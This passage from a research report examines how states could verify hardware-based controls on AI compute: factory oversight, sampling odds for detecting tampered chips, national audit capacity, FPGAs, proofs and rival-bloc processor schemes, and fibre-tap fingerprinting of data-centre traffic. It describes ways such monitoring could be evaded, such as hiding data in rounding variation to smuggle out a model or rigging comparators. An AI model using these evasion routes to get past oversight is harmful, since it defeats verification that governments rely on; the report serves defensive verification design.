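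Ilhan, Withers and colleagues at Oxford (2026) reached a similar view in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, which surveys attacks and defences from design through to manufacture. They conclude that no single technique gives enough protection and recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips where a successful attack would do most damage. They also suggest that neutral third parties could do the verifying. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) take the survey to mean that no one technique is sufficient against a highly capable adversary. They add that nobody can patch flaws in the hardware once a chip is in use, whereas a manufacturer can usually replace bad firmware. They chose to design monitoring equipment that does not need a processor both sides trust.

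Combining several checks adds much less assurance if they all share the same weakness. For instance, an electron microscope and an infrared camera both miss a change that has no visible shape, so using both would not help, but an electrical test might still catch it.

Nuclear arms control specialists have faced this problem for longer. A country that lets foreign inspectors measure its warheads fears that the instrument will reveal design secrets, and the inspectors fear that their hosts have altered the instrument to give false readings. Specialists call the work of reassuring the hosts certification and the work of reassuring the inspectors authentication. They generally accept that they cannot prove a complicated processor has no hidden functions, so they prefer simple instruments.

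Inspectors also rely on random choice. The hosts might supply ten identical instruments, from which the inspectors pick one to use and another to take home and dismantle. If the hosts had altered only one of the ten, the inspectors would have a one in ten chance of using it. If they had altered all ten, the dismantled one should show it. Random choice offers less protection with AI chips, because almost every chip that is not inspected is used in a data centre.

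### Watching the factory

Since nobody can image every chip, Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body, the main member states or both oversee the production of flexHEG devices from start to finish. Where possible, the factory's machines would be locked to the agreed design, and a representative of the body would have to authorise any other design.

People from each major bloc would be on site at all times, along with security cameras. Staff would undergo background checks for links to intelligence agencies, and finished parts would travel between sites in packaging that shows any tampering.

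Someone other than the manufacturer would run automated tests on every guarantee processor. Chips from each production line would go to testing sites at random, so a factory could not steer bad ones towards a site it had corrupted. Customers would also receive a random mix of devices, making it hard for an attacker to buy up a particular batch.

Inspectors would then take a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, for closer study. They would feed the devices unusual inputs to look for odd behaviour, and attack the enclosure to see whether it disabled the device as it should. They would also image the chips in detail, though perhaps only some of them because of the expense. Outside security researchers could also obtain random devices to attack. The oversight process would be public, and intelligence agencies and others would be invited to try to defeat it, with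 rewards for success.

Aarne and Petrie argue that an attacker would have to beat several largely independent defences. The attacker would need to corrupt factory equipment while observers watched, then rig the random routing, then rely on no bad chip being examined under the microscope. They think this would be extremely difficult even for a small number of chips, and that tampering with devices after production would be easier.

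This is plausible if the attacker is a criminal group or a foreign spy agency, but less so if it is the government of the country where the factory is. That government might influence the factory's managers, guards and equipment suppliers all at once, so the defences would be less independent than they look. Foreign observers would help if they understood the machines they were watching. But the proposal gives each major bloc one observer, so a small state would depend on whoever its bloc sent.

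### How many chips would inspectors have to sample?

The value of the sample depends on how many chips the attacker has altered. Suppose inspectors pick a share *p* of all chips at random, and *n* of the chips are bad. Each bad chip has a chance of $1-p$ of escaping the sample. The chance that all of them escape is $(1-p)^n$, and so the chance that the inspectors pick at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

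Aarne and Petrie use the same expression in a footnote but describe it as the probability that no bad chips are sampled, when it gives the probability that at least one is. With a sampling rate of one in a thousand and 1,000 bad chips, the chance of sampling none is 37%. Their conclusion that such a batch has a 63% chance of being caught is correct, as long as the inspectors can recognise a bad chip.

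| Bad chips | 0.1% sampled (1,000 per million) | 0.3% sampled (3,000 per million) | 1% sampled (10,000 per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 bad chips, inspectors would need to sample about 0.3% of production, or 3,000 chips in every million. If there were only ten bad chips, they would need to sample about 26%, which is not feasible if the test destroys the chip.

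The number of compromised chips an attacker needs depends on its goal. According to Aarne and Petrie, a state would have to compromise many devices to cheat on limits to AI training. A few might be enough to break rules on how people use or adjust a finished model, and a single one might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system. Sampling one chip in a thousand would therefore be a reasonable defence against large-scale cheating on training, but almost useless against the theft of one model.

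Whether a government could find a hidden off-switch by sampling its imported chips depends on how many the factory had altered. If the factory had altered every chip, a handful of samples would be enough. If it had altered only 1,000 in a million and chips were allocated to customers at random, a buyer of 10,000 would expect to receive about ten altered chips. A foreign power could not do much damage to a data centre by switching off ten chips, but it might still learn something from ten chips that copied data.

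The percentages in the table also assume that inspectors image every chip they sample and never miss an alteration. If they imaged only one in ten of those chips, as the proposal's allowance for cheaper testing might permit, the 63% chance would fall to about 10%. If they imaged them all but spotted only half of the altered ones, it would fall to 39%, the same as if they had sampled one chip in two thousand instead of one in a thousand. Sampling twice as many chips would make up for those misses.

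Chips from a corrupted production line would probably all carry the same alteration, so if a microscope could not detect it in one chip, imaging more would probably not help. If there is an even chance that the microscope can detect the alteration, the inspectors have about a 32% chance of catching the 1,000 bad chips, and could not exceed 50% even if they imaged all million. They would do better to add a different kind of test than to image more chips.

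Sampling is much easier when the test leaves the object intact. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same formula to records of data-centre traffic and calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a developer who misreported 0.1% of them. To get about the same odds with chips, inspectors would have to destroy roughly as many working devices and image each one in detail. As an illustration, if a laboratory needed a week per chip, 3,000 chips would keep 58 laboratories busy for a year.

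## Which states and firms can carry out these audits today?

Dozens of states have people who could check published firmware. Perhaps a dozen states have publicly shown that they can attack a secure chip in a laboratory or photograph the circuits of an older chip. Nobody outside the companies that make leading AI accelerators has publicly shown that they can check an entire accelerator.

The people and equipment needed for these audit tasks generally get scarcer in this order: reading and rebuilding firmware, reviewing a hardware design, attacking a device physically, imaging a mature-node chip, imaging a leading-edge chip, and watching a factory with enough knowledge to notice that something is wrong. A state may be able to do a later task but not an earlier one. Security agencies and chip factories train different people, so a country can be very good at making chips and poor at finding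 hidden functions in them.

### Reading firmware and circuit designs

Most middle-income countries could reach the lowest step. The US National Security Agency offers Ghidra, a free program that turns machine instructions back into code an engineer can read, and hobbyists and security companies have practised this kind of analysis on ordinary software for decades. The number of people matters more than the equipment. Britain's Huawei centre had about 40 staff to examine one manufacturer's products.

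Reviewing a circuit description takes chip engineers, who mostly live where companies design chips. Indian officials often claim that India has about a fifth of the world's chip designers, many of them employed by foreign firms, though the country has no leading-edge factory. Universities can also do serious work at this level. The processor core in OpenTitan, an open security chip, began as a project of ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna. Engineers who test designs look for mistakes, though, and finding a deliberately disguised flaw also takes security training.

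### Attacking a device

Europe is unusually well equipped for these audits because of the smart card. A thief can take a bank card home and work on it for months, much as a treaty partner could with an AI chip in its own building. Card makers have therefore long paid independent laboratories to attack their chips with lasers, probes and voltage glitches. Riscure and Brightsight, both founded in Delft in the Netherlands, grew by doing this work. France has a laboratory at the research institute CEA-Leti in Grenoble, Germany has one at TÜV Informationstechnik in Essen, and Japan has ECSEC. China's state evaluation centre, CNITSEC, also tests security chips.

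These laboratories mostly attack chips a few millimetres wide. A flexHEG enclosure would surround a much larger device that draws hundreds of watts and needs cooling and fast data connections. Few people have experience attacking anything like that.

Aarne and Petrie expect the main attackers to be the participating states, which would know how the oversight system worked. The governments best able to test an enclosure would therefore also be best able to defeat it, and they might prefer not to publish everything they found.

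### Photographing the circuits

Public research on reading chips from images lags well behind chip manufacturing. *SoK* covers 187 papers on reverse engineering, and 40 publications on extracting circuits from chips report the process node. Most of the 40 cover nodes between 180 and 28 nm, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four cover FinFETs, transistors with an upright fin that arrived at 22 nm in about 2012, and none cover the gate-all-around transistors that followed in about 2022. Today's leading accelerators use FinFETs at nodes of around 5 and 3 nm.

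The academic groups behind this work are in a handful of countries. They include Ruhr University Bochum and the Technical University of Munich in Germany, the University of Florida in the United States, the microelectronics institute IMB-CNM in Barcelona and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Their equipment for preparing and photographing samples can cost millions of dollars. They also struggle to build on one another's results. *SoK* tried to reproduce the main findings wherever researchers had released their tools or data, and succeeded for seven papers. It predicts that people will always have to correct some of the software's output by hand.

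Commercial laboratories have examined much smaller features. TechInsights in Ottawa has long dominated the business of taking chips apart for paying customers. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) presented the first public results from a rival laboratory that their firm, SemiAnalysis, spent a year and a half building in Oregon. The team measured individual transistor fins in a Huawei phone chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made on a 7 nm-class process. SemiAnalysis has also sold teardowns of data-centre chips.

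That shows that a private company can see the smallest features of an advanced chip, but not that it can audit the chip. The team cut thin slices through selected areas, and the fin measurements came from what Ahmad and Wagner call "a handful of cuts." Their images of the logic cells were about 560 nm wide, while the whole chip covered about 140 square millimetres. Photographing one slice from edge to edge would take around 21,000 such images, and the chip could be sliced in an enormous number of places. Customers usually want to know how a competitor made a chip, and a few good samples can show that, but an auditor looking for one altered circuit doesn't know where to cut.

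### Watching a factory with understanding

A leading-edge chip goes through more than a thousand production steps over several months. Someone who had never run such a process could watch every step and miss a substitution. Most of the people who would notice one have worked for TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea or Intel in the United States, or for the companies that supply their machines. Japan is trying to return to this group through Rapidus, a government-backed company developing a 2 nm process.

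The United States has the best-known programme for overseeing chip production. Its defence department accredits trusted suppliers, which must protect chips and designs from tampering at each stage. Accreditation covers mainly mature and specialised chips, and it works because the suppliers are under American jurisdiction. A government could not copy the programme for a factory in another jurisdiction, such as Taiwan or Arizona.

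Many more states could observe a mature-node factory. Malaysia, for example, has its own foundry, SilTerra, and the German company X-FAB runs another in Sarawak. Engineers from either would understand much of what they saw in a plant making guarantee processors on a mature node. They would help less in a plant making the accelerators.

The table gives examples of public evidence. It leaves out secret capabilities and much of what companies can do in their own laboratories.

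| State | Firmware and design | Physical attacks and imaging | Chip factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSA; most large accelerator designers | NIST; University of Florida; SemiAnalysis | Leading edge: Intel, TSMC in Arizona |
| China | Huawei and other designers | CNITSEC | 7 nm-class: SMIC |
| Taiwan | MediaTek and other designers | Company laboratories | Leading edge: TSMC |
| South Korea | Samsung | Company laboratories | Leading edge: Samsung; memory: SK Hynix |
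| Japan | Sony, Renesas | ECSEC | Rapidus, in development; mature nodes |
| Germany | Federal cyber-security office (BSI) | TÜV Informationstechnik; Bochum; Munich | Mature: Infineon |
| France | National cyber-security agency (ANSSI) | CEA-Leti | Mature: STMicroelectronics |
| Netherlands | NXP | Riscure; Brightsight | Mature: NXP; lithography machines: ASML |
| United Kingdom | NCSC; Huawei centre | University of Cambridge | A few small plants |
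| Singapore | Universities and foreign firms | Nanyang Technological University | Mature: GlobalFoundries |
| Malaysia | Universities and foreign firms | Laboratories in foreign-owned plants | Mature: SilTerra, X-FAB |
| Indonesia, Vietnam, Philippines | Universities; national cyber-security bodies | Little public evidence | Mostly packaging and testing |

### The companies that know the chips best

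Very few companies make AI accelerators or the parts that go into them. NVIDIA has over 80% of the accelerator market, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that doesn't explain how it measured the share. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. Google, Amazon and AMD are the other large designers.

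The American designers rely on the same manufacturer, TSMC, which makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. TSMC also does the advanced packaging that joins the processor to its memory, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes. According to Chatham House, TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns.

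Three firms, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. An auditor would have to examine these stacks too, because each one rests on its own small logic chip. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of NVIDIA's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

NVIDIA and TSMC have information and access that an auditor lacks. NVIDIA has the circuit description and the layout, and TSMC has the layout and the details of the process. Machines in the factory photograph the wafers as the layers are built up, so the manufacturer can look for faults without destroying a finished chip. Nobody can get that view once the chip has left the plant. But NVIDIA and TSMC also have the most opportunity to hide something, and their governments can put pressure on them, so a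 relying state would learn almost nothing by asking TSMC to confirm that the company had built a chip honestly.

Outside experts have limited independence. TechInsights and SemiAnalysis sell their services to the industry they examine, and a government worried about American interference would be asking companies in Canada or the United States to investigate American chips.

University researchers also need the manufacturers' help. *SoK* calls for realistic practice material, meaning commercial designs that researchers may legally use, supplied with the correct answers. Only manufacturers can provide this for modern chips, and *SoK* acknowledges that the idea is idealistic because companies may have no reason to cooperate.

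Governments with their own experts face a milder version of the problem, since they still accept some findings on trust. According to *SoK*, an agency that hires a contractor to reverse-engineer a chip cannot independently verify the result because the contractor's tools and data are proprietary.

### Where the chips are

Most AI computing power is in countries that can audit at least part of it. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. Other countries had the remaining 18% or so. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore cover most of the chips, and both countries have capable laboratories.

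A study reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* found 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large data centres. Of these, 132 had AI accelerators, spread over 33 countries, 24 of which had equipment suitable for training models. The 33 include the United States and China. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and several European states have strong laboratories or factories, but many of the other countries have shown no ability to examine a chip.

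Southeast Asia has many such hosts. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), companies have announced accelerator capacity in Malaysia, an AI cloud with NVIDIA in Indonesia and data-centre infrastructure for AI in the Philippines. Of the five countries that Washington brought under export licensing in November 2026, Singapore has the strongest public record in chip imaging. Brazil, another of the five, has Sirius, a modern X-ray source of the same general type as the Swiss one, but would need chip specialists and a lot of time on the machine to use it for audits.

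A host government might not be able to obtain a chip to test. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Accelerators in Johor or Jakarta may therefore belong to a foreign company that does not want one dissolved in acid for a test. The government could buy its own chips, but a seller that knew about the test could supply clean ones, so the government would want chips from the same deliveries as those in the data centre.

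Strong industrial states are in a similar position when they import accelerators. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 of NVIDIA's Rubin processors, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Japan makes some of the world's best chip-making and measuring equipment, so it could probably examine parts of a Rubin chip in detail, but it would have no published design to compare them with.

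The map is incomplete because the site-by-site database behind Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing power in September 2026. Smuggled chips are harder to locate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million NVIDIA H100s into China by the end of 2025. Chinese laboratories would therefore have had plenty of American chips to take apart, despite the export rules.

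### What intelligence agencies may be able to do

Several states could rank higher if their secret programmes were counted. *SoK* describes national security and supply-chain assurance as the main practical uses of chip reverse engineering. Researchers released tools or data for 10% of papers with defence funding or affiliations and 7% of those with industry affiliations, compared with 19% of the rest. Forty publications named a process node and 39 did not.

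IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme called RAVEN that aimed to image every layer of a 10 nm chip within weeks. The public results on modern chips, including the X-ray work in Switzerland, cover tiny samples by comparison. The United States and China may both be able to do more than has been published. When China's cybersecurity regulator questioned NVIDIA about backdoors in 2025, outsiders could not tell whether Chinese laboratories had found something suspicious, found nothing, or been unable to look properly.

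A state that relies on others' audits gains little from auditing capacity that is kept secret. An agency that finds a hidden function in a widely used chip may want to exploit it, and one that finds nothing may not want to reveal how closely it can look. The public record is therefore a reasonable guide to whose audits a small state could use, though not to which states could cheat.

### What a newcomer could build in five years

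A state like Vietnam, with good universities, some chip packaging plants and no tradition of hardware security, could form a team to read and rebuild firmware within about two years. Meanwhile, a few chip engineers could practise on OpenTitan and Caliptra. Kits for simple voltage attacks cost from hundreds to a few thousand dollars, though laser equipment costs far more.

Imaging would take longer. SemiAnalysis built its laboratory in a year and a half, but it did so in Hillsboro, where Intel does much of its research and experienced people are easy to find. According to *SoK*, trained staff are scarce in chip reverse engineering, and universities are one of the few ways into the field. A newcomer would have to send students abroad for several years or hire foreigners. The reviewers also warn that European export rules on dual-use technology could cover even open-source tools for reading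 chips.

Money is less of an obstacle. If the state hired 20 firmware specialists, eight chip engineers and seven laboratory staff at an average cost of $120,000 a year each, it would spend $21 million over five years. Another $10 million might buy a modest imaging laboratory. The total of $31 million is roughly the price of a thousand high-end accelerators at $30,000 each. These figures are illustrative, and buildings, repairs and failed attempts could easily double them.

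Factory knowledge would grow even more slowly. Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% over ten years, according to *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026). Even if it succeeds, its workers would gain experience with silicon that has already been fabricated. The state could recruit one or two people who had worked in a leading-edge plant, but not a team able to follow every stage of production.

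By the end of the fifth year, such a state might be able to audit much of a small security processor if the makers published its firmware, circuit description and layout and built it on a mature node. The state could rebuild each firmware release, review the circuits and image a few samples. At the Bochum team's error rate, one person could check the false alarms from a chip with a million standard cells in under a week, spending five minutes on each.

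Auditing a whole accelerator would be infeasible. NVIDIA's Blackwell processor has 208 billion transistors, and the company doesn't publish its design. Even for a hypothetical accelerator with only a billion cells and a published layout, the same work would take one person about 16 years, assuming images at least as clear as those of the 28 nm chip. NVIDIA also releases new chips every year or two, so the state's auditors would probably still be working on one generation when the next came out.

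## Can governance hardware be designed so that less of it needs auditing?

Designers can make governance hardware easier to audit by putting the functions that governance depends on into a small, simple device, so that auditors can ignore most of the accelerator. They can also use several devices from rival makers that check one another, so that no single device has to be trusted. A state new to auditing that could audit a small security chip after five years, but not an accelerator, would gain a lot if it only had to audit the chip.

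### A small processor beside a large one

Petrie and Aarne expect a guarantee processor to be much easier to audit than an accelerator. It can be smaller and simpler, and its makers could publish the design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. Because it sits between the accelerator and the outside world, it can check the work without relying on the accelerator's internal circuits.

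This spares a treaty partner from auditing most of the accelerator. A host government worried about hidden functions gains less, because the guarantee processor could stop an accelerator from secretly sending data over the network but not from shutting itself down on a date set at the factory.

The size of the processor depends on its job. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to double-check the work of one of the 192 main computing units in an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. A 192nd of Blackwell's transistors is about a billion, whereas a security chip with a million standard cells has perhaps ten million transistors. The newcomer's team could not audit a processor with about a billion transistors unless much of it consisted of identical repeated units.

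A guarantee processor is hardest to tamper with when it is on the same piece of silicon as the accelerator, but Petrie and Aarne warn that deep integration would make outside audits difficult. They suggest keeping it as a distinct block whose design its makers can publish. As with Caliptra, an auditor would still have to check the block's connections to the unpublished circuits around it. The quickest option is to reprogram processors that NVIDIA already puts on its GPUs, reportedly 10 to 40 on each, but this saves the least auditing because outsiders would have to check firmware running on a proprietary chip.

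A designer could also choose something much simpler than a processor, such as a power meter outside the machine, which is easy to audit but proves much less. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) analyses what an inspector could learn from one. The operator controls the clock speeds and number formats, which affect how much power a calculation uses, and the meter cannot by itself confirm that the declared work ran.

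### Reprogrammable chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip with a grid of repeated logic blocks. The owner loads a configuration file that connects the blocks into a circuit, and can load a different one later. The manufacturer of a blank FPGA does not know which blocks will later hold a secret key or count signatures, so it would struggle to plant a useful alteration. The owner can make this harder still by switching between configurations that do the same job with different blocks. Petrie and Aarne add that the uniform structure might make physical inconsistencies easier to find, since an altered block should stand out from its neighbours.

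If the governance circuit is built on an FPGA, it becomes a configuration file that engineers can publish and check, much like firmware. A state with a firmware team and a few chip engineers could do most of the checking. It would still need to trust the blank chip and the software, usually supplied by the FPGA's manufacturer, that produces the file.

Some parts of an FPGA are the same in every configuration. Cankaya and colleagues mention the fixed external connections, which an attacker can find in advance. In *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?*, Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn (2025) reviewed ways to look for hidden circuits in FPGAs and concluded that the effective ones are infeasible for chip buyers. For instance, a laser technique can reveal dormant circuits without triggering them, but a technician has to remove the chip from its board, often open its package, and use a specialised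 microscope. Another method uses early readings from temperature sensors inside the FPGA as its baseline, so it can miss a hidden function that was there from the start.

The typical buyer that Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues consider runs critical infrastructure such as an energy network, so a state with a hardware laboratory could do better than such a buyer. Buyers can also demand security certificates, but they point out that these have a limited scope and that a dominant manufacturer may decline to obtain them.

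### Proofs that anyone can recheck

A proof is much harder to write than to check, so formal verification could let a small state use a proof that it couldn't write itself. The proof of the seL4 kernel covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years, including building the tools, but a computer can recheck it in hours.

Its engineers would still need to read the specification carefully. A proof that a secret key never leaves the chip, for example, would not reveal a circuit that halts the chip when it receives a certain message, unless the specification also required that no message can halt it. Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues add that some methods explore only a limited number of steps and can miss a function that stays dormant for longer. A proof about the design is also not evidence of what the factory made.

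Aarne and Petrie think a guarantee processor's logic and firmware are well suited to these checks. Physical defences such as the secure enclosure are much less suitable, so they think rival states may need to develop a new enclosure together. States with little experience of physical attacks would have to rely on whoever took part in developing it.

### Slow chips that check fast ones

Manufacturing a guarantee processor on a mature process node would let more laboratories photograph it and more states send observers who understand the factory. The main drawback is speed. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2015) addresses the problem that a chip from a trusted factory might be orders of magnitude slower or more expensive than an advanced one. It proposes that the advanced, untrusted chip do the work and also compute a mathematical proof that the work is correct. The slower,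 trusted chip checks only the proof. This is worthwhile only if producing and checking the proof takes fewer resources than doing the whole job on the slow chip.

An auditor would then not need to look for flaws that make the fast chip give wrong answers, but the proof would not prevent the chip from leaking data or refusing to work.

Researchers are developing similar proofs for AI models, including zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing about the secret data behind a claim. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), cryptographic proofs let anyone verify a result without trusting the hardware that produced it, but they take a lot of computation. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single NVIDIA A100 to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text).

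In the working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), Cankaya suggests that random checks could make this practical. An operator with a fleet of 200,000 GPUs could use 100 of them to generate proofs for about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If every proof passed, an inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's requests broke the rules. The calculation assumes the same fairly small model and leaves out the computation needed to reproduce AI chips' rounding errors inside a proof, which remains an open problem.

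Proofs would suit a relying state well because it could check them on ordinary computers from several manufacturers. But they would cover only the work the operator declared, so the state would need another way to detect undeclared work and hidden functions.

### Two processors from rival blocs

Rival states could also avoid inspecting each other's processors by putting one from each side in every device. Aarne and Petrie describe a scheme in which two blocs each design and manufacture a guarantee processor to the same specification. Both processors receive the same data, and the device locks down if their outputs differ.

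Suppose an American processor has a backdoor that makes it report a false number of calculations. The Chinese processor beside it reports the true number, the outputs differ, and the device stops. Each bloc can trust the reports as long as its own processor reports correctly. Aarne and Petrie think this works best when there are only two blocs and the members of each trust one another.

A state outside both blocs, such as Brazil, might be unable to audit either processor. But a false report would require both processors to produce the same wrong result, so Brazil could accept the reports if it believed the blocs would not collude. Brazil would still be exposed to any flaw in the shared specification, because both processors would reproduce the flaw.

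An attacker who could alter the part that compares the outputs might let mismatched results through, so Aarne and Petrie concede that this part still needs a secure enclosure that both sides trust. They suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. The extra hardware might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip, which they do not think rules out the design.

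The duplicates also create a new risk. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge in a footnote that using several manufacturers may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the use of the chip. If a mismatch locks the device, either bloc could stop it by making its own processor give a wrong answer on command. It could then blame a malfunction, since a cosmic ray flipping a bit might also cause a mismatch. Cankaya's draft calls this the attribution problem and proposes that the parties agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

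Petrie and Aarne also mention using three processors and letting the majority decide. The numbers below assume that the comparing part works correctly.

| Arrangement | Compromised processors needed to pass a false result | Compromised processors needed to stop the device |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 | 1 |
| Two that must agree | 2 | 1 |
| Three that must all agree | 3 | 1 |
| Three with a majority vote | 2 | 2 |

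Brazil could accept the reports if it believed the blocs would not collude, but to rule out a shutdown it would have to believe that neither bloc would act alone. If its data centres used the two-processor design, either of two foreign governments could switch them off, instead of just one. Majority voting would solve this only if there were a third manufacturer independent of both blocs.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc build the enclosures for the chips the other uses. Each would then have a strong reason to make enclosures the other could not open. Aarne and Petrie reject this arrangement for guarantee processors, because a flaw in the part that checks operating licences might let one bloc restrict the other's chips. A state that cannot build enclosures would have nothing to exchange and would have to accept someone else's.

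### Monitoring without a processor that both sides trust

Cankaya and colleagues propose a system in which neither side has to trust the other's processors. Their equipment sits on the optical fibres that connect a data centre to the outside world, so nobody has to modify the accelerators.

The inspector's equipment computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the data passing in and out, and sends the inspector only the hashes. Later, the inspector picks some hashes and asks the operator to produce the matching data. The operator puts the data into a closed facility, where computers rerun the work and check that the results match. If enough of these checks succeed, the inspector can be confident that the operator had no spare capacity for undeclared work.

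An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides light between two fibres, gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector's equipment sends. The operator recomputes the hashes and compares them with this copy to check that the equipment sends only hashes. The operator also controls a relay that forwards the hashes at regular times, so that the inspector's equipment cannot hide a message in their timing. Another splitter lets the inspector's equipment compare the relay's output with the hashes it originally sent, to check that the relay has not altered them.

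Network traffic also contains values that have to be unpredictable, and whoever chose them could use them to smuggle out information. The two sides therefore produce these values together. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it, then both reveal their numbers and the equipment combines them. Neither side can steer the result because it commits before seeing the other's number.

The only parts both sides have to inspect are simple optical ones, such as the splitters and the one-way links. They contain no logic that could hide a function. Cankaya's draft suggests that a microscope would be enough to check the simplest kind of splitter. If a part needed destructive testing, inspectors could replace it and take the original to a laboratory.

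When Cankaya and colleagues presented the complete system in 2026, it was still a design, and they acknowledged that it needed empirical validation. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. Most of the parts already exist separately. The German stock exchange uses dozens of FPGA-based devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers at Rice University have built equipment that removes hidden messages from traffic at 100 gigabits per second. Amodo is studying whether passive splitters work reliably at the highest data-centre speeds. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers several months.

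The largest known leak is through the AI model's own answers. A rerun may not reproduce an answer exactly because of tiny rounding differences, and an operator could hide data in that variation. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak up to about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They think exact reruns could close the leak. One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that this would require operators to rebuild and freeze their whole software stack. Cankaya replied that finished models already give identical results on repeated runs under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for finished models but not for training.

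The system depends on the monitored fibres being the only way data can leave. Inspectors would have to check cables, watch who enters the building and listen for radio signals. Many more states could train people to do that than to photograph a chip.

### What a state without its own chips would need

Under a strict rule in Cankaya's draft, each side should distrust any chip that it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. The rule follows from the limits of chip inspection, and Ilhan and colleagues likewise found no single technique sufficient. A state that follows the rule no longer has to inspect other states' chips, but it has to own a chip that it trusts.

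The United States and China can both make chips suitable for this, but Indonesia and the Philippines cannot, and they could not solve the problem by spending more. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a commercial FPGA costing $4,000 or less could hash 410 gigabits per second with about 13% of its logic. The Philippines could afford thousands of them, but would have to buy them from a foreign manufacturer.

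The trusted chip does not have to be advanced. Cankaya's draft separates it from the fast hardware that reruns AI work in the closed facility. A small trusted device gives an ordinary accelerator the inputs but not the result that the operator claimed, then compares the accelerator's answer with the claim. A compromised accelerator therefore cannot simply copy the claimed result.

A foundry with a mature process might be able to produce such a device, and that would change which states are in a strong position. Malaysia's SilTerra could plausibly make one, although it would use foreign machines and design software. Britain has much more experience than Malaysia of auditing foreign firmware but only a few small chip plants.

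A state with no foundry could buy simple chips from several rival countries, through sellers who do not know what the chips are for, and run the same calculation on all of them. Cankaya's draft recommends equipment from different supply chains as a safeguard even for states that make their own. Almost any processor can compute hashes, so this would work well for checking stored records. It would be harder at the full speed of a data-centre link, because fewer companies sell chips that are fast enough. This safeguard is weaker than making chips at home, but nearly any state could use it.

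The closed facility would hold at least three separate computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party, and nothing would leave until their outputs matched. Japan or the Netherlands could probably supply its own trusted computer as the third party. A state without secure sourcing could not, and would have to accept whatever result the other parties' computers agreed on.

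### AI tools for small audit teams

Simpler designs still leave code to read, and AI can now do some of the reading. In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) describe a system of AI agents, also called MJOLNIR, that looks for flaws in open security chips. They tested it on the firmware and circuit descriptions of Caliptra, OpenTitan and a related project, OpenPRoT.

One agent reads the project's documents and summarises which parts of the chip trust which others. Other agents each read one file and report possible flaws, and a sceptical reviewer rejects those the code does not support. For each remaining flaw, another agent writes a test that triggers it in the project's own simulator. The system checks that the test has not altered the code under test.

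The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown security flaws. Some were missing safeguards, which an attacker could exploit only with another advantage, such as physical access. Even so, engineers had been reviewing these designs in public for years and had missed many flaws.

The tool could be especially useful to a small team because it wastes little of the team's time. Caliptra's maintainers judged findings on one part of its firmware without knowing which system had produced them. They accepted all 24 of the tool's findings when it used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash model, compared with 67% to 79% of the findings from four simpler AI systems using the same model. A small team could also rerun the tests itself. But the reviewing agent is sometimes too strict. With Flash, it wrongly dismissed eight of the 18 known flaws that the other agents had found.

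The system found ten of 34 known flaws in Caliptra's core firmware with Flash, and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026 with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. OpenAI decided to limit the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. These limits are meant to keep attackers out, but a government team in Hanoi looking for flaws in an American security chip would be asking for the same help as an attacker.

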